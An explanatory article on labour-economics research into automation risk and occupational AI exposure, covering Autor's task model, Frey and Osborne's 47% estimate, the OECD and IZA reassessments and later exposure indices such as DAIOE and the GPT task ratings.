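# IZA research on automation risk and occupational exposure to AI

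## IZA, the task framework and the 47% estimate, up to 2013

Automation risk is the estimated probability that existing technology could do the work of an occupation, or of one worker's job. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) placed 47% of US employment in a high-risk group. Later studies that started from the same expert judgments arrived at 9% and 14%. Osborne and Frey (2018) tried to explain the gap in *Automation and the future of work*. Related research scores occupations for their exposure to AI, without deciding whether AI would replace workers or help them. Much of this debate appeared in the discussion papers of the IZA Institute of Labor Economics.

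The Deutsche Post Foundation set up IZA in Bonn in 1998 as an independent center for labor economics and policy advice. According to the IZA@LISER Network's *History of IZA*, the institute came to coordinate more than 2,000 researchers around the world and to publish the largest discussion paper series in the field. IZA's catalogue listed 18,323 papers around the end of 2025. The series publishes preliminary work by staff and network members before it appears in a refereed journal. IZA does not vouch for the conclusions. *Digitalization and the Future of Work* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2019), for example, carries the usual notice on its cover that the opinions are the authors' own and that IZA takes no institutional policy positions.

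The Bonn institute no longer operates. After the logistics company DHL Group ended its funding, the Deutsche Post Foundation announced in *Strategic Realignment of the Deutsche Post Stiftung* (2025) that it would turn to climate and sustainability and end IZA's operations on December 31, 2025. That August, IZA (2025) told its members that the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER), a public institute with a staff of about 200, would take over the network and the paper series from January 1, 2026. The network is now called the IZA@LISER Network, and its papers still appear as IZA Discussion Papers.

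### Skills, tasks and routine work

*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor 2013), IZA Discussion Paper 7178, summarizes the framework behind nearly all the later estimates. David Autor, an MIT economist, began by criticizing the textbook production function, which assumes a fixed relation between labor and capital, so that machines either replace a given kind of worker or make that worker more productive. Real machines do both, and the division of work between machines and people changes over time. An airport check-in kiosk hands out boarding passes in place of the gate agent, while the same computer system helps the agent find a stranded passenger another flight.

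Autor distinguished tasks from skills, which the textbook model treats as the same, to describe how the division of work between people and machines changes. A task is a unit of work that produces some output, and skills are the capabilities that workers use to perform it. The distinction doesn't matter if people with a given skill always do the same tasks. Once a machine takes over some of those tasks, workers still have the skill but must apply it to other tasks, perhaps less productively.

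Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed an explanation of which tasks machines take over. They called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them down, even if they perform the task easily. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check. Repetitive tasks can also be nonroutine. Mopping a floor, for example, requires visual recognition and constant adjustment to the surroundings, which made it very hard to program.

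To test the idea, they matched job requirements from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government catalogue, to census and survey data on workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, the economy used less labor in routine tasks and more in nonroutine analytic and interactive ones. The shift was concentrated in industries that computerized quickly. It was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers spread, and it appeared at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce cannot be the main explanation. The model could account for 60% of the estimated shift in relative demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations whose titles had stayed the same, which makes an occupational title an unreliable guide to the work people do.

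Even when a task can be automated, it goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. Autor pointed to Nissan, which used robots heavily in its Japanese plants and sparingly in India. The company had access to much the same technology in both countries, but Indian labor was cheap.

### The assignment model

Autor formalized this with a model that he had developed with Daron Acemoglu in 2011. A single final good comes out of a continuum of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1 in order of complexity. In the case that he concentrated on, total output Y depends on the amount y(i) of each task as follows, with i running from 0 to 1:

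ln Y = ∫ ln y(i) di

More of one task can partly make up for less of another, but production stops if any task falls to zero. Low-, middle- and high-skilled workers and capital can all, in principle, perform a given task. In slightly simplified notation:

y(i) = a(i)·l(i) + b(i)·m(i) + c(i)·h(i) + d(i)·k(i)

Here l, m, h and k are the amounts of low-, middle- and high-skilled labor and of capital used in task i, and a, b, c and d are their respective productivities in that task. The model's central assumption is that the ratios a/b and b/c fall as i rises. As tasks become more complex, middle-skilled workers therefore become more productive relative to low-skilled workers, and high-skilled workers become more productive relative to both.

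Without capital (d = 0), competition assigns the simplest tasks to low-skilled workers, the most complex to high-skilled workers, and everything in between to the middle group. Wages and the two cut-offs between groups adjust together until the groups on either side of each cut-off can do the marginal task at equal cost.

Machines may become the cheapest way to perform a range of tasks inside the middle block. Autor placed these tasks there because he judged that routine, codifiable work was done mostly, though not exclusively, by people with a high school diploma or some college. The displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which makes their labor cheaper. They then start to take over tasks from the groups on either side, so the lower cut-off moves down and the upper one moves up.

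Total output rises because the automated tasks now cost less and producers use more of them. This makes labor in every other task more valuable, which raises the middle group's wage. Two other effects lower it: the same number of people share fewer tasks, and at the edges they do work for which they are less well suited. The wage can rise or fall overall, and Autor thought a fall in the real wage "perhaps even likely" in realistic cases.

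An example with invented numbers shows how the two outcomes can occur together. Under the logarithmic form above, each task receives an equal share of total spending, so a group's wage bill equals the fraction of tasks it performs multiplied by Y. Suppose the middle group starts with 40% of the tasks and the other two with 30% each. Machines take over 10 percentage points of the middle group's share, and the middle group takes 2 points from each of the other groups, which leaves it with 34%. Its wage falls unless total output grows by nearly 18% (40 divided by 34). The low- and high-skilled groups, now at 28% each, need growth of only about 7% to stay even. If output grows by 10%, wages rise for these two groups but fall for the middle group.

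Displaced workers may not put equal pressure on the skill groups above and below them. If they compete more easily for low-skilled work than for high-skilled work, most of the pressure falls on low-skilled workers, and the gap between the top and the bottom widens. The model can also explain employment polarization, in which the highest- and lowest-paid occupations grow at the expense of those in the middle. Clerical, sales and production occupations had been shrinking as a share of employment in the United States and many European countries for three decades.

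### Three ways to measure a task

The model needs data on who does what, and no standard source supplied them. Autor described three substitutes.

The crudest approach is to use occupations, grouped into broad families such as clerical, production or service. This hides similarities between jobs in different families. An office clerk and an assembly-line operator both do a lot of codifiable work, and a truck driver and a food service worker both rely on vision and adapting to their surroundings, but no official classification groups either pair together.

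A second method attaches standardized descriptors to each occupation. In the United States these come from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles or its successor, O\*NET, a database of the tasks, skills and abilities of each occupation. Autor had used both sources and was "only moderately comfortable" with them. The 2009 release of O\*NET had 400 rating scales, many of them vague, so researchers had to choose among them, and their choices could shape the result. A more serious problem is that each descriptor has only one value per occupation, which hides all differences among people with the same job title. Without regular updates to the database, the values also don't reflect changes in the occupation over time.

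The remaining option is to ask workers. German surveys had done so since 1979, and researchers using them found that most of the change in the country's task structure up to 1999 had happened within detailed occupations, which occupational averages cannot show. Self-reports can also mislead. Autor and the sociologist Michael Handel asked Americans how much of their workday went into short, repetitive tasks. Service workers reported about as much as clerical workers, and transportation workers reported substantially more. The respondents answered sensibly, but they were describing how repetitive the work felt to them. Autor concluded that surveys should ask which concrete tasks people perform, and that outside experts should decide which of those tasks a machine could do.

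Autor was wary of using such measures to make predictions. He listed among the field's pitfalls the temptation to forecast the future of work with confidence from "the very modest understanding that we have developed to date". He also argued that many jobs combine routine and nonroutine tasks because the work is done better that way. A software company can use a database to find known fixes and hire someone to read them out over the phone, but customers get better help from a technician who understands the problem. Where tasks are hard to separate in this way, a machine that can do half of them does not replace half of the workers. Autor expected many middle-skill jobs, including those of medical technicians and skilled repair workers, to survive for this reason, though he labeled this a conjecture.

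### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Eight months later, in September 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, released a working paper that produced just the kind of number Autor had been cautious about. They kept the production function from the 2003 study and redrew the boundary inside it:

Q = (S + C)^(1−β) · N^β

Q is output, C is computer capital, S is labor in tasks susceptible to computers, N is labor in tasks that are not, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. Computers replace S one for one and make N more productive. In 2003, S covered only routine work. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning, given enough data, had extended it to many nonroutine tasks. Engineers now understood city driving and handwriting, the textbook cases of nonroutine tasks, well enough to automate many tasks of that kind. For the next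 decade or two, they expected computers to remain unable to do work that runs into one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation in cluttered settings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

For the 47% estimate, a group of machine learning researchers first labeled 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt most confident about. They read each occupation's O\*NET job description and task list and judged whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform its tasks, given enough data. They labeled an occupation 1 if they considered all of its tasks automatable, allowing for some simplification of the work, and 0 otherwise.

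Next, Frey and Osborne described every occupation by nine O\*NET variables that stand for the bottlenecks:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions, for perception and manipulation;
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts, for creative intelligence;
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others, for social intelligence.

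They used the level of ability that the occupation requires for every variable except cramped space. That variable records how often work in cramped spaces occurs. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is a low level, packing oranges quickly is a medium one and open-heart surgery is a high one.

They then trained a classifier, an algorithm that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones. It assigns each occupation a hidden score f, which they interpreted as its automatability, and converts the score into a probability:

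P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

They used a Gaussian process for f, a flexible statistical method that gives similar scores to occupations with similar values on the nine variables. Unlike a linear model, it allows one variable to matter only when another is high. For an occupation far from all of the labeled examples, the probability moves toward one half, so a middling figure can reflect a lack of similar examples as much as a mixed job.

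To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the labels, predicted the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. The average AUC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one, was 0.894. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The linear alternative scored 0.827. These are good results, but the predictions were tested against the researchers' own labels. The test shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern in the O\*NET data, and the scores would have been just as high if the experts had all shared the same mistaken idea of what computers could do. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can check an occupation's true label until someone automates it.

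Trained on all 70 labeled occupations, the classifier produced probabilities of automation for 702 occupations, covering 138 million jobs, or about 97% of US employment. The 702 included the original 70, because the authors regarded their own labels as noisy measurements that the overall pattern might correct. For example, the experts had labeled waiters non-automatable, but the classifier rated them automatable.

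In the last step, Frey and Osborne set cut-offs at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and summed the 2010 employment of the occupations in each band. The high-risk band held 47% of employment, the medium band 19% and the low band 33%. The high-risk total includes every worker in an occupation with a probability above 0.7, but no workers in an occupation at 0.69. The 47%, roughly 65 million jobs, is therefore the share of employment in occupations above the cut-off, not an average probability or an expected number of job losses.

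The high-risk group included most transportation, office support and production workers, along with a large share of workers in services, sales and construction. Paralegals were rated high risk and lawyers low. The probability of automation fell as wages and education rose, which set the Oxford estimate apart from the earlier task literature. Computers had so far replaced mainly middle-wage work, but Frey and Osborne expected the next wave of automation to replace mainly low-wage work.

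### What the authors said it did not predict

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their figure concerns what is technologically possible over an unspecified number of years. It ignores regulation, public resistance, and wages and the price of capital, which were the deciding factors in Autor's Nissan example. It takes the 2010 mix of jobs as given and covers only the substitution of machines for workers, so it leaves out new occupations and the growth that cheaper production brings elsewhere. In 2018 Osborne and Frey said more bluntly that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation.

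The second half of that is hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper, which defined jobs at risk as those its authors expected could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". It also described the probability scale as a rough timeline, with high-risk occupations automated first. The paper therefore did give a time frame, although readers who took 47% as a forecast ignored its caveats.

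Frey and Osborne also acknowledged that, because they estimated the chance that a whole occupation becomes automatable, they missed cases in which machines take over some tasks and free the worker for others. Their method assigns every worker in an occupation the same risk, whatever tasks that person does. Autor had described this weakness of the occupation-based approach in January, and economists who later revised the 47% estimate started from it.

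## The task-based reassessments and the reply to them, 2016 to 2021

Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeping clerk in the United States the same 98% probability of automation, regardless of the tasks each one did. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) estimated a separate probability for each worker and found only 9% of US jobs above the 70% cut-off. The three economists worked at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, and the OECD commissioned and published the study, so the 9% figure originated outside IZA. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) published a short journal version, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, in *Economics Letters*. Arntz and colleagues repeated the argument in their 2019 paper on macroeconomic effects.

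### From occupations to individual workers

The data came from PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks people how often they do tasks such as giving presentations, selling, or reading manuals at work. Arntz and colleagues converted the answers into rough shares of working time. A task got the value 1/30 if the worker did it less than monthly and 1/7 if the worker did it monthly but not weekly, with higher values for more frequent tasks. They then divided each value by the worker's total.

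They collected no new judgments about what machines can do. They took Frey and Osborne's probabilities as the outcome and looked for the worker characteristics that went with them. The matching was awkward, because Frey and Osborne had scored 702 detailed occupations, while the PIAAC data placed workers only in broad groups (the two-digit level of ISCO, the international classification of occupations). A respondent could belong to any of the detailed occupations in the group. The authors therefore entered each US respondent several times, once for each candidate probability, and ran the following procedure:

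1. Give all of a worker's candidate probabilities equal weight.
2. Regress the candidates on the worker's characteristics, using a fractional response model, which is a regression for outcomes between 0 and 1.
3. Predict a single probability for the worker from that regression, and shift weight toward the candidates closest to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

Candidate j for worker i gets the weight

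w(i,j) = f(ŷ(i) − y(i,j)) / Σₖ f(ŷ(i) − y(i,k))

where y is a candidate probability, ŷ is the prediction, f is the standard normal bell curve, and the sum runs over all of the worker's candidates. If the probabilities enter as fractions, this reweighting is quite gentle. A candidate that matches the prediction exactly gets at most about 1.65 times the weight of one at the opposite end of the scale, so a lot of averaging across the broad group survives.

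The predictors included about two dozen tasks, along with age, sex, education, income, test scores, firm size and the education the job requires. Predicted risk fell with the time a worker spent influencing or training others, giving presentations, reading professional publications or programming. It rose with selling, exchanging information and using fingers or hands. The last result is odd because Frey and Osborne treated finger dexterity as a bottleneck to automation. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found the same reversal in the original scores, where occupations that need more finger and manual dexterity have higher probabilities of automation. They thought the expert labels were the likely source. A model trained to reproduce the 2013 scores will have the same kinds of problems.

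Arntz and colleagues then applied the US relationship to workers in 20 other countries, assuming that the same tasks carry the same risk everywhere. The share of workers at high risk ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria, and averaged 9%. The mix of industries and occupations explained little of the difference from the United States. People in the same occupation reported different tasks in different countries.

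### Why the starting point was 38%

In the 2017 paper, the US share falls from 38% to 9%, other things equal. Both figures are shares of jobs with an automation risk above 70%, as *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, a Das Progressive Zentrum essay on the same research, makes clear. The 38% comes from applying the occupation-based approach to the PIAAC workers, so it is a fairer comparison for the 9% than Frey and Osborne's 47%.

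The occupation-based estimate in the 2016 study was 38%, below Frey and Osborne's 47%, most likely because the study used broad occupation codes. Arntz and colleagues gave each worker every candidate probability in the broad group, equally weighted, whereas Frey and Osborne had used actual employment in each detailed occupation. If a broad group contains four occupations, and the only high-risk one employs 70% of the group's workers, weighting by employment puts 70% of the group at high risk, compared with 25% under equal weights. The error could go in either direction, but it seems to have lowered the total in the US data. The two studies also used different samples of workers. On this reading, the change of data accounts for 9 points of the fall from 47% to 9%, and the new model accounts for the other 29.

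(Confusingly, 38% is also the *average* automation probability that the 2016 study predicted for US workers. That is a different quantity.)

To show why individual tasks matter, the authors returned to the bookkeeping clerks. In another US survey, one with detailed occupation codes, only 24% of clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The rest did at least some interactive work, which the authors considered hard to automate. This is decent evidence that clerks' jobs differ. The authors' other example, retail salespeople, is less convincing. Frey and Osborne put their automation risk at 92%, and only 4% worked without either kind of interaction, so the occupation hardly varies in this respect. Either the 92% was too high for all of them, or contact with customers does not protect a job, since an online shop removes both the salesperson and the conversation.

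### What the cut-off does

The share of jobs at high risk depends heavily on how spread out the probabilities are. If half of all jobs score 95% and the other half 5%, the average is 50% and half of the jobs are at high risk. The average is also 50% if every job scores 50%, but then no job is at high risk.

The two US estimates differ in a similar way. Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, while the worker-level predictions of Arntz and colleagues are closer to the middle, with a median of 35%. The average risk can therefore be substantial even though the high-risk share is 9%. The 2013 result also depends on the cut-off. Using 2010 employment figures for employees only, Coelli and Borland found 64% of US workers in occupations with a probability above 0.5, 48% above 0.7, and 31% above 0.9.

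The OECD's second attempt, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), used a finer occupational classification and chose PIAAC questions that corresponded to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. The finer codes came from the Canadian sample, according to Quintini's conference slides on the study, *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2019). Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70%, and that a further 32% fell between 50% and 70%. The 14% came to more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% would raise the OECD figure to 46%, against 64% for Frey and Osborne, and narrow the gap between the two studies from 33 points to 18. The comparison is rough because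 the countries differ.

### Two IZA papers

Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, IZA Discussion Paper 11829, used a different survey, the European Skills and Jobs Survey. In spring 2014, it had asked 48,676 employees aged 24 to 65 in the 28 countries then in the EU how important various skills were for their jobs and how often they did routine or autonomous work. Of these, 14,097 had given a job title or description detailed enough to help link the survey to the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne's experts had labeled. Pouliakas estimated how skill needs varied with those labels and used the result to predict the risk for EU employees. About 14% faced a very high risk. The risk was higher among men, less-skilled workers, and people in private-sector jobs that offered no training.

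Both studies start from the same labels, so the agreement with the OECD's 14% is weaker support than it seems. The survey also measures the bottlenecks only loosely. It had no good question on caring for others, and the study had to use "technical skills", which includes knowledge of particular products, as a proxy for manual dexterity. The 14,097 were telephone respondents and those online respondents who had trouble finding their occupation in a list, so they were not a random subsample.

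Josten and Lordan (2019), in *Robots at Work*, IZA Discussion Paper 12520, started from an existing classification instead of the 70 labels. It treats the most routine third of occupations as automatable. For the remaining occupations, they searched Google Patents for the occupation's name together with "robot", "automation" or "artificial intelligence", and read the most relevant results. They called an occupation fully automatable if technology looked like a viable substitute for the worker, and "polarized automatable" if they expected machines to take over only part of the market. For example, robots might replace waiters in budget restaurants while people continue to serve in expensive ones.

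Applied to EU employment data for 2013 to 2016, this classification put 47% of jobs in one of the two automatable categories, including 35% in the fully automatable one. The routine-work classification alone gave 27%. The match with Frey and Osborne's 47% is something of a coincidence, since the new figure covers Europe and includes occupations that machines would only partly take over. The estimate is still based on occupations, so it does not answer the objection about variation between workers. A patent is also evidence only that somebody is working on a substitute, not that the substitute works. Josten and Lordan tried to address this by searching news reports for successful pilots, which produced a classification that correlated at 0.85 with the original.

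### Frey and Osborne's reply

In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey called the ZEW and OECD estimates "extremely low" and questioned how the researchers had reached them.

They objected that the ZEW study was not really task-based, because it used sex, age, education and income as predictors. They wrote that such a model would rate a female taxi driver with a PhD as less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades, even though a driver's sex and education don't affect whether a car can drive itself.

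The published coefficients support part of this. If the model has the usual logistic form, then for a worker with a predicted risk of 50%, being a woman instead of a man lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, so the complaint about sex is weak. A university degree, compared with the lowest level of schooling, lowers it by about 12 points. Spending one standard deviation more of one's working time on influencing people, which has the largest effect of any single task on this measure, lowers it by between 3 and 4 points. The tasks taken together may still matter more than education, and a well-educated clerk may do harder work that the questionnaire misses. In that case, however, education is a proxy for unmeasured tasks, and the authors cannot attribute the whole fall in risk to the tasks they measured.

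But none of this explains much of the gap with 47%. Osborne and Frey acknowledged that the OECD's 2018 study left out demographic variables, and its estimate was still 14%.

Frey and Osborne argued against the OECD study that, because both sides' only evidence on automatability was the 70 labeled occupations, the better model was the one that more accurately predicted labels hidden from it. Their non-linear classifier did substantially better than the OECD's linear model on AUC, the ranking measure they had used in 2013. They added that the classifier's performance on hidden labels justified its confidence, including its many probabilities near 0 and 1.

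The accuracy claim is plausible, but AUC cannot settle this dispute because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks occupations. Multiplying all of Frey and Osborne's probabilities by 0.7 would leave the AUC unchanged but reduce the high-risk share from 47% to zero. The hidden labels also came from occupations that the experts had felt sure about, so they provide little evidence of how confident a model should be about others. A linear model does not necessarily produce a low figure either. When Coelli and Borland fitted a simple linear logit model to the same labels, 54% of workers were above the cut-off, more than with the original scores.

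Osborne and Frey also doubted that tasks vary much within occupations. They argued that taxi drivers and cashiers do essentially the same work everywhere, and that companies can simplify tasks to suit a new machine, as farms did for the tractor. The point about simplification is sound, because a survey of current tasks cannot show how employers would reorganize the work. The German surveys that Autor cited and the bookkeeping example both suggest that tasks do vary within occupations, but it is unclear whether they vary enough to lower the estimate from 38% to 9%.

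Coelli and Borland reject the 47% estimate, but like Osborne and Frey, they concluded that variation within occupations does not seem to explain the ZEW result. They attributed it mainly to the PIAAC data, whose 39 broad groups blur the differences between occupations. That can't be the whole explanation either, because the OECD's finer codes raised the figure only to 14%. Osborne and Frey asked the OECD to publish the spread of risk among workers in each occupation, which would have been the most direct test of how much variation within occupations matters.

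### An Austrian comparison of models

Stephany and Lorenz (2021) argued in *The Future of Employment Revisited* that the choice of statistical model explains most of the disagreement. Unlike most others in this debate, they collected their own expert opinions. In an online survey in December 2017 and January 2018, 35 Austrian machine learning specialists and company representatives answered yes or no to whether technology would substitute "to a significant degree" within ten years for the characteristic tasks of each of the 100 most common occupations in Austria. Although this is a weaker criterion than full automation, only 18% said yes for waiters, an occupation that Frey and Osborne's classifier had rated automatable, compared with 93% for bookkeeping clerks.

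The authors linked these answers to PIAAC respondents and compared two models. One was a yes-or-no model trained on the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed. The other, a fractional model like the one ZEW had used, predicted the share of experts who said yes. Both used the tasks and characteristics of individual workers, and so allowed for variation within occupations. Even so, the yes-or-no model produced a risk distribution with two peaks and a large high-risk group, while the fractional model produced a bell-shaped distribution with few workers at high risk. The ranking of the main occupational groups hardly changed between the models.

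This is strong evidence that individual task data do not automatically lower the high-risk share. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the model itself, because the inputs changed too. The yes-or-no model's data left out the occupations that divided the experts, while the fractional model's data included them with middling values, such as 63% for accountants. Arntz and colleagues fitted their fractional model to Frey and Osborne's finished probabilities, which were already concentrated at the extremes, so some of the movement toward the middle must have come from the broad occupation groups and from how loosely the survey answers predicted the scores. The OECD's 2018 study is hard to reconcile with the Austrian account, because its median probability was 48% even though, by Osborne and Frey's description, it relied on the yes-or-no labels.

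All of the reassessments built on the 2013 study treat the judgments from one Oxford workshop as the truth, and no choice of model can fix this weakness. Wolters (2020) pointed it out in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, noting that the experts had to assume that all the necessary data would be available. He also found some of the resulting scores hard to believe. Airline pilots got 18% and industrial truck operators 93%, even though autopilots already did most of the flying on a typical passenger flight. Coelli and Borland had similar doubts about accountants and auditors, whom the experts labeled fully automatable even though the occupation's official task list includes interviewing employees and advising management.

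The OECD's *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022) rated individual skills and abilities instead of whole occupations. It found that even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18% to 27% of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable.

### A test against US employment

Coelli and Borland also tested the 2013 probabilities by comparing them with the change in US employment in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The full range of probabilities predicted employment growth better than the high-risk label did. A probability of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth, a statistically significant difference, although the probabilities explained only about 2% of the variation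 between occupations.

The scores lost most of this predictive power once Coelli and Borland grouped occupations into four older categories, which separate routine from nonroutine work and cognitive from manual work. The estimated effect shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant. The four categories remained jointly significant, with routine cognitive occupations, such as clerical work, growing by only about 1%. Coelli and Borland concluded that the 2013 scores added nothing to the routine-task approach as a guide to employment. The two classifications overlap considerably, with 81% of routine cognitive employment in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group, compared with 12% of nonroutine cognitive employment.

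Frey and Osborne never claimed to predict employment, as Coelli and Borland acknowledged at the outset. Coelli and Borland tested only whether the scores had *some* explanatory power, which seems reasonable if technology is an important influence on employment. Still, employers can take years to adopt a technology that is already capable of doing a job, and five years is a short time to wait. The results are therefore evidence against using the scores to forecast jobs, as many governments and consultancies had done, but much weaker evidence about whether the experts were right about what machines could do. For example, Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides at high risk, and the occupation grew from 1.14 million workers in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018, but that growth doesn't show that machines couldn't do the work.

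## Measures of occupational exposure to AI, 2018 to 2026

Frey and Osborne's experts had to decide whether machines could do all of an occupation's tasks. From 2018, economists increasingly asked only how much AI's capabilities overlap with the work people do in an occupation, and expressed this overlap as an AI exposure score. A high score means that AI is relevant to a lot of the work, whether or not anyone uses it.

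Measuring exposure avoids the hardest judgment in the earlier studies, but an exposure score is harder to check than a probability of automation. A score of 0.6 is not a probability, and the occupation could grow or shrink without contradicting it. If the scores do measure relevance, though, highly exposed workers and firms should use AI more than others. Two studies from 2026 test this.

### A weighted sum

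Most exposure scores have the form

E(o) = Σₖ w(o,k) · c(k)

E(o) is the exposure of occupation o, and k runs over a list of tasks or abilities. The weight w(o,k) is the importance of item k in the occupation, and c(k) is AI's capability in it. If the weights sum to 1, exposure is the average of AI's capability across the items, weighted by their importance in the occupation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's capability is 0.8 in written comprehension and 0.1 in manual dexterity, and that no other ability matters. A chief executive with weights of 0.9 on comprehension and 0.1 on dexterity scores 0.73. An orthodontist with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 scores 0.38.

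The weights usually come from O\*NET, so these scores are occupation-based too. The measures differ mostly in how researchers estimate c(k).

### Benchmarks, patents and ratings

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans used benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI researchers track performance. Seamans outlined the method at an OECD (2024) webinar. It starts with ten AI applications, such as language modeling and image generation. Crowdsourced judgments link these to 52 human abilities, and O\*NET weights link the abilities to about 800 occupations. In simplified form, AI's capability in ability k is

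c(k) = Σₐ x(a,k) · p(a)

where p(a) is AI's progress in application a and x(a,k) is the strength of the link between that application and the ability. The benchmarks are objective, but the links are still people's opinions about, say, how much language modeling has to do with oral comprehension.

The three economists published one version of their index in 2018 and another in 2021. Engberg, Görg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Unboxed and Jobs*, IZA Discussion Paper 16717, described the 2018 index as backward-looking and the 2021 index as an attempt to predict AI's future impact. They built on both to produce a yearly index, DAIOE (dynamic AI occupational exposure). In the general formula, c(k) becomes c(k,t), where t is the year. They collected benchmark results for 2010 to 2023 from two public databases and sorted them into nine applications covering games, vision and language. The benchmarks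 include chess, Atari games and the ImageNet competition, in which AI systems label photographs.

An occupation's DAIOE score can rise more in some years than in others, depending on how much AI improves at the applications relevant to that occupation. Researchers can also use the index to separate the effect of language models from that of image recognition. LISER used the index in *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026).

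Engberg and colleagues also assumed that jobs with more social interaction are less exposed. They found the highest exposure in white-collar jobs with relatively little social interaction, but the link to low social interaction partly reflects that assumption.

Michael Webb took c(k) from patents instead. His 2019 measure compares the text of AI patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks, so an occupation scores high if many of the patents describe similar tasks. This method requires no panel of experts but, like Josten and Lordan's patent searches, it can count inventions that never work.

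Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked directly about each task. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes the GPT models that they were assessing. They covered 19,265 O\*NET tasks and 2,087 more general work activities. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 put each item in one of three classes:

- E0, no exposure: a language model saves little or no time, or lowers the quality of the work.
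- E1, direct exposure: a language model alone could cut the time by at least half, at the same quality.
- E2, exposure with added software: a language model alone could not do this, but software built on top of it could.

In the general formula, c(k) is 0 for an E0 task and 1 for an E1 task. The authors chose three different values for an E2 task, using 0 in their α measure, one half in β, and 1 in ζ.

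Take an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four are exposed only with added software, and three are unexposed:

- α = 3/10 = 0.3
- β = (3 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.5
- ζ = (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7

Although the raters agree on every task, the occupation is 30%, 50% or 70% exposed, depending on the measure. The scores also depend on the task weights. For most of their results, Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. If the three directly exposed tasks were supplemental and the other seven core, the scores would drop to 18%, 41% and 65%.

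The choice of measure matters just as much for the whole economy. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. The share was 19% under β and 49% under ζ. On all three measures, exposure tended to rise with the preparation a job requires, at least up to the second-highest level, and better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. Frey and Osborne had found the opposite for automation risk.

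Human raters and GPT-4 gave the same answer about direct exposure 81% of the time, but this figure overstates their agreement. Each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters assigning that many labels at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 answers was 0.22. On ζ they agreed 82% of the time, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. The raters were therefore reasonably consistent about which tasks language models could eventually speed up, but much less so about which tasks the models could already speed up on their own.

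Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that the human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. When rating the general work activities, the raters mostly did not know which occupation was involved. The activity "execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, applies both to casino cashiers, who do it in person, and to online merchants, who need only a computer.

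### Newer models and newer measures

The rubric for the 2023 ratings referred to the models then available through ChatGPT, which were the GPT-3.5 family. Anything that needed image capabilities counted as E2. The E2 ratings also depended on what the raters could imagine someone building. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues in which the same method gave notably different scores for more recent models, but it still uses the original 2023 ratings.

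The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has updated its own measure of occupational exposure to AI. *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*, by Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, presented an earlier version that linked 328 benchmarks to 59 tasks through 14 cognitive abilities. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026) uses 352 benchmarks, 108 tasks and 127 occupations, and covers 2008 to 2024. Exposure grew exponentially in all occupational groups, though high-skilled occupations remained more exposed than elementary ones. The JRC weights each benchmark by how intensively researchers work on it. These weights measure research activity more than performance, so many new papers on a problem could raise exposure before anyone solves it.

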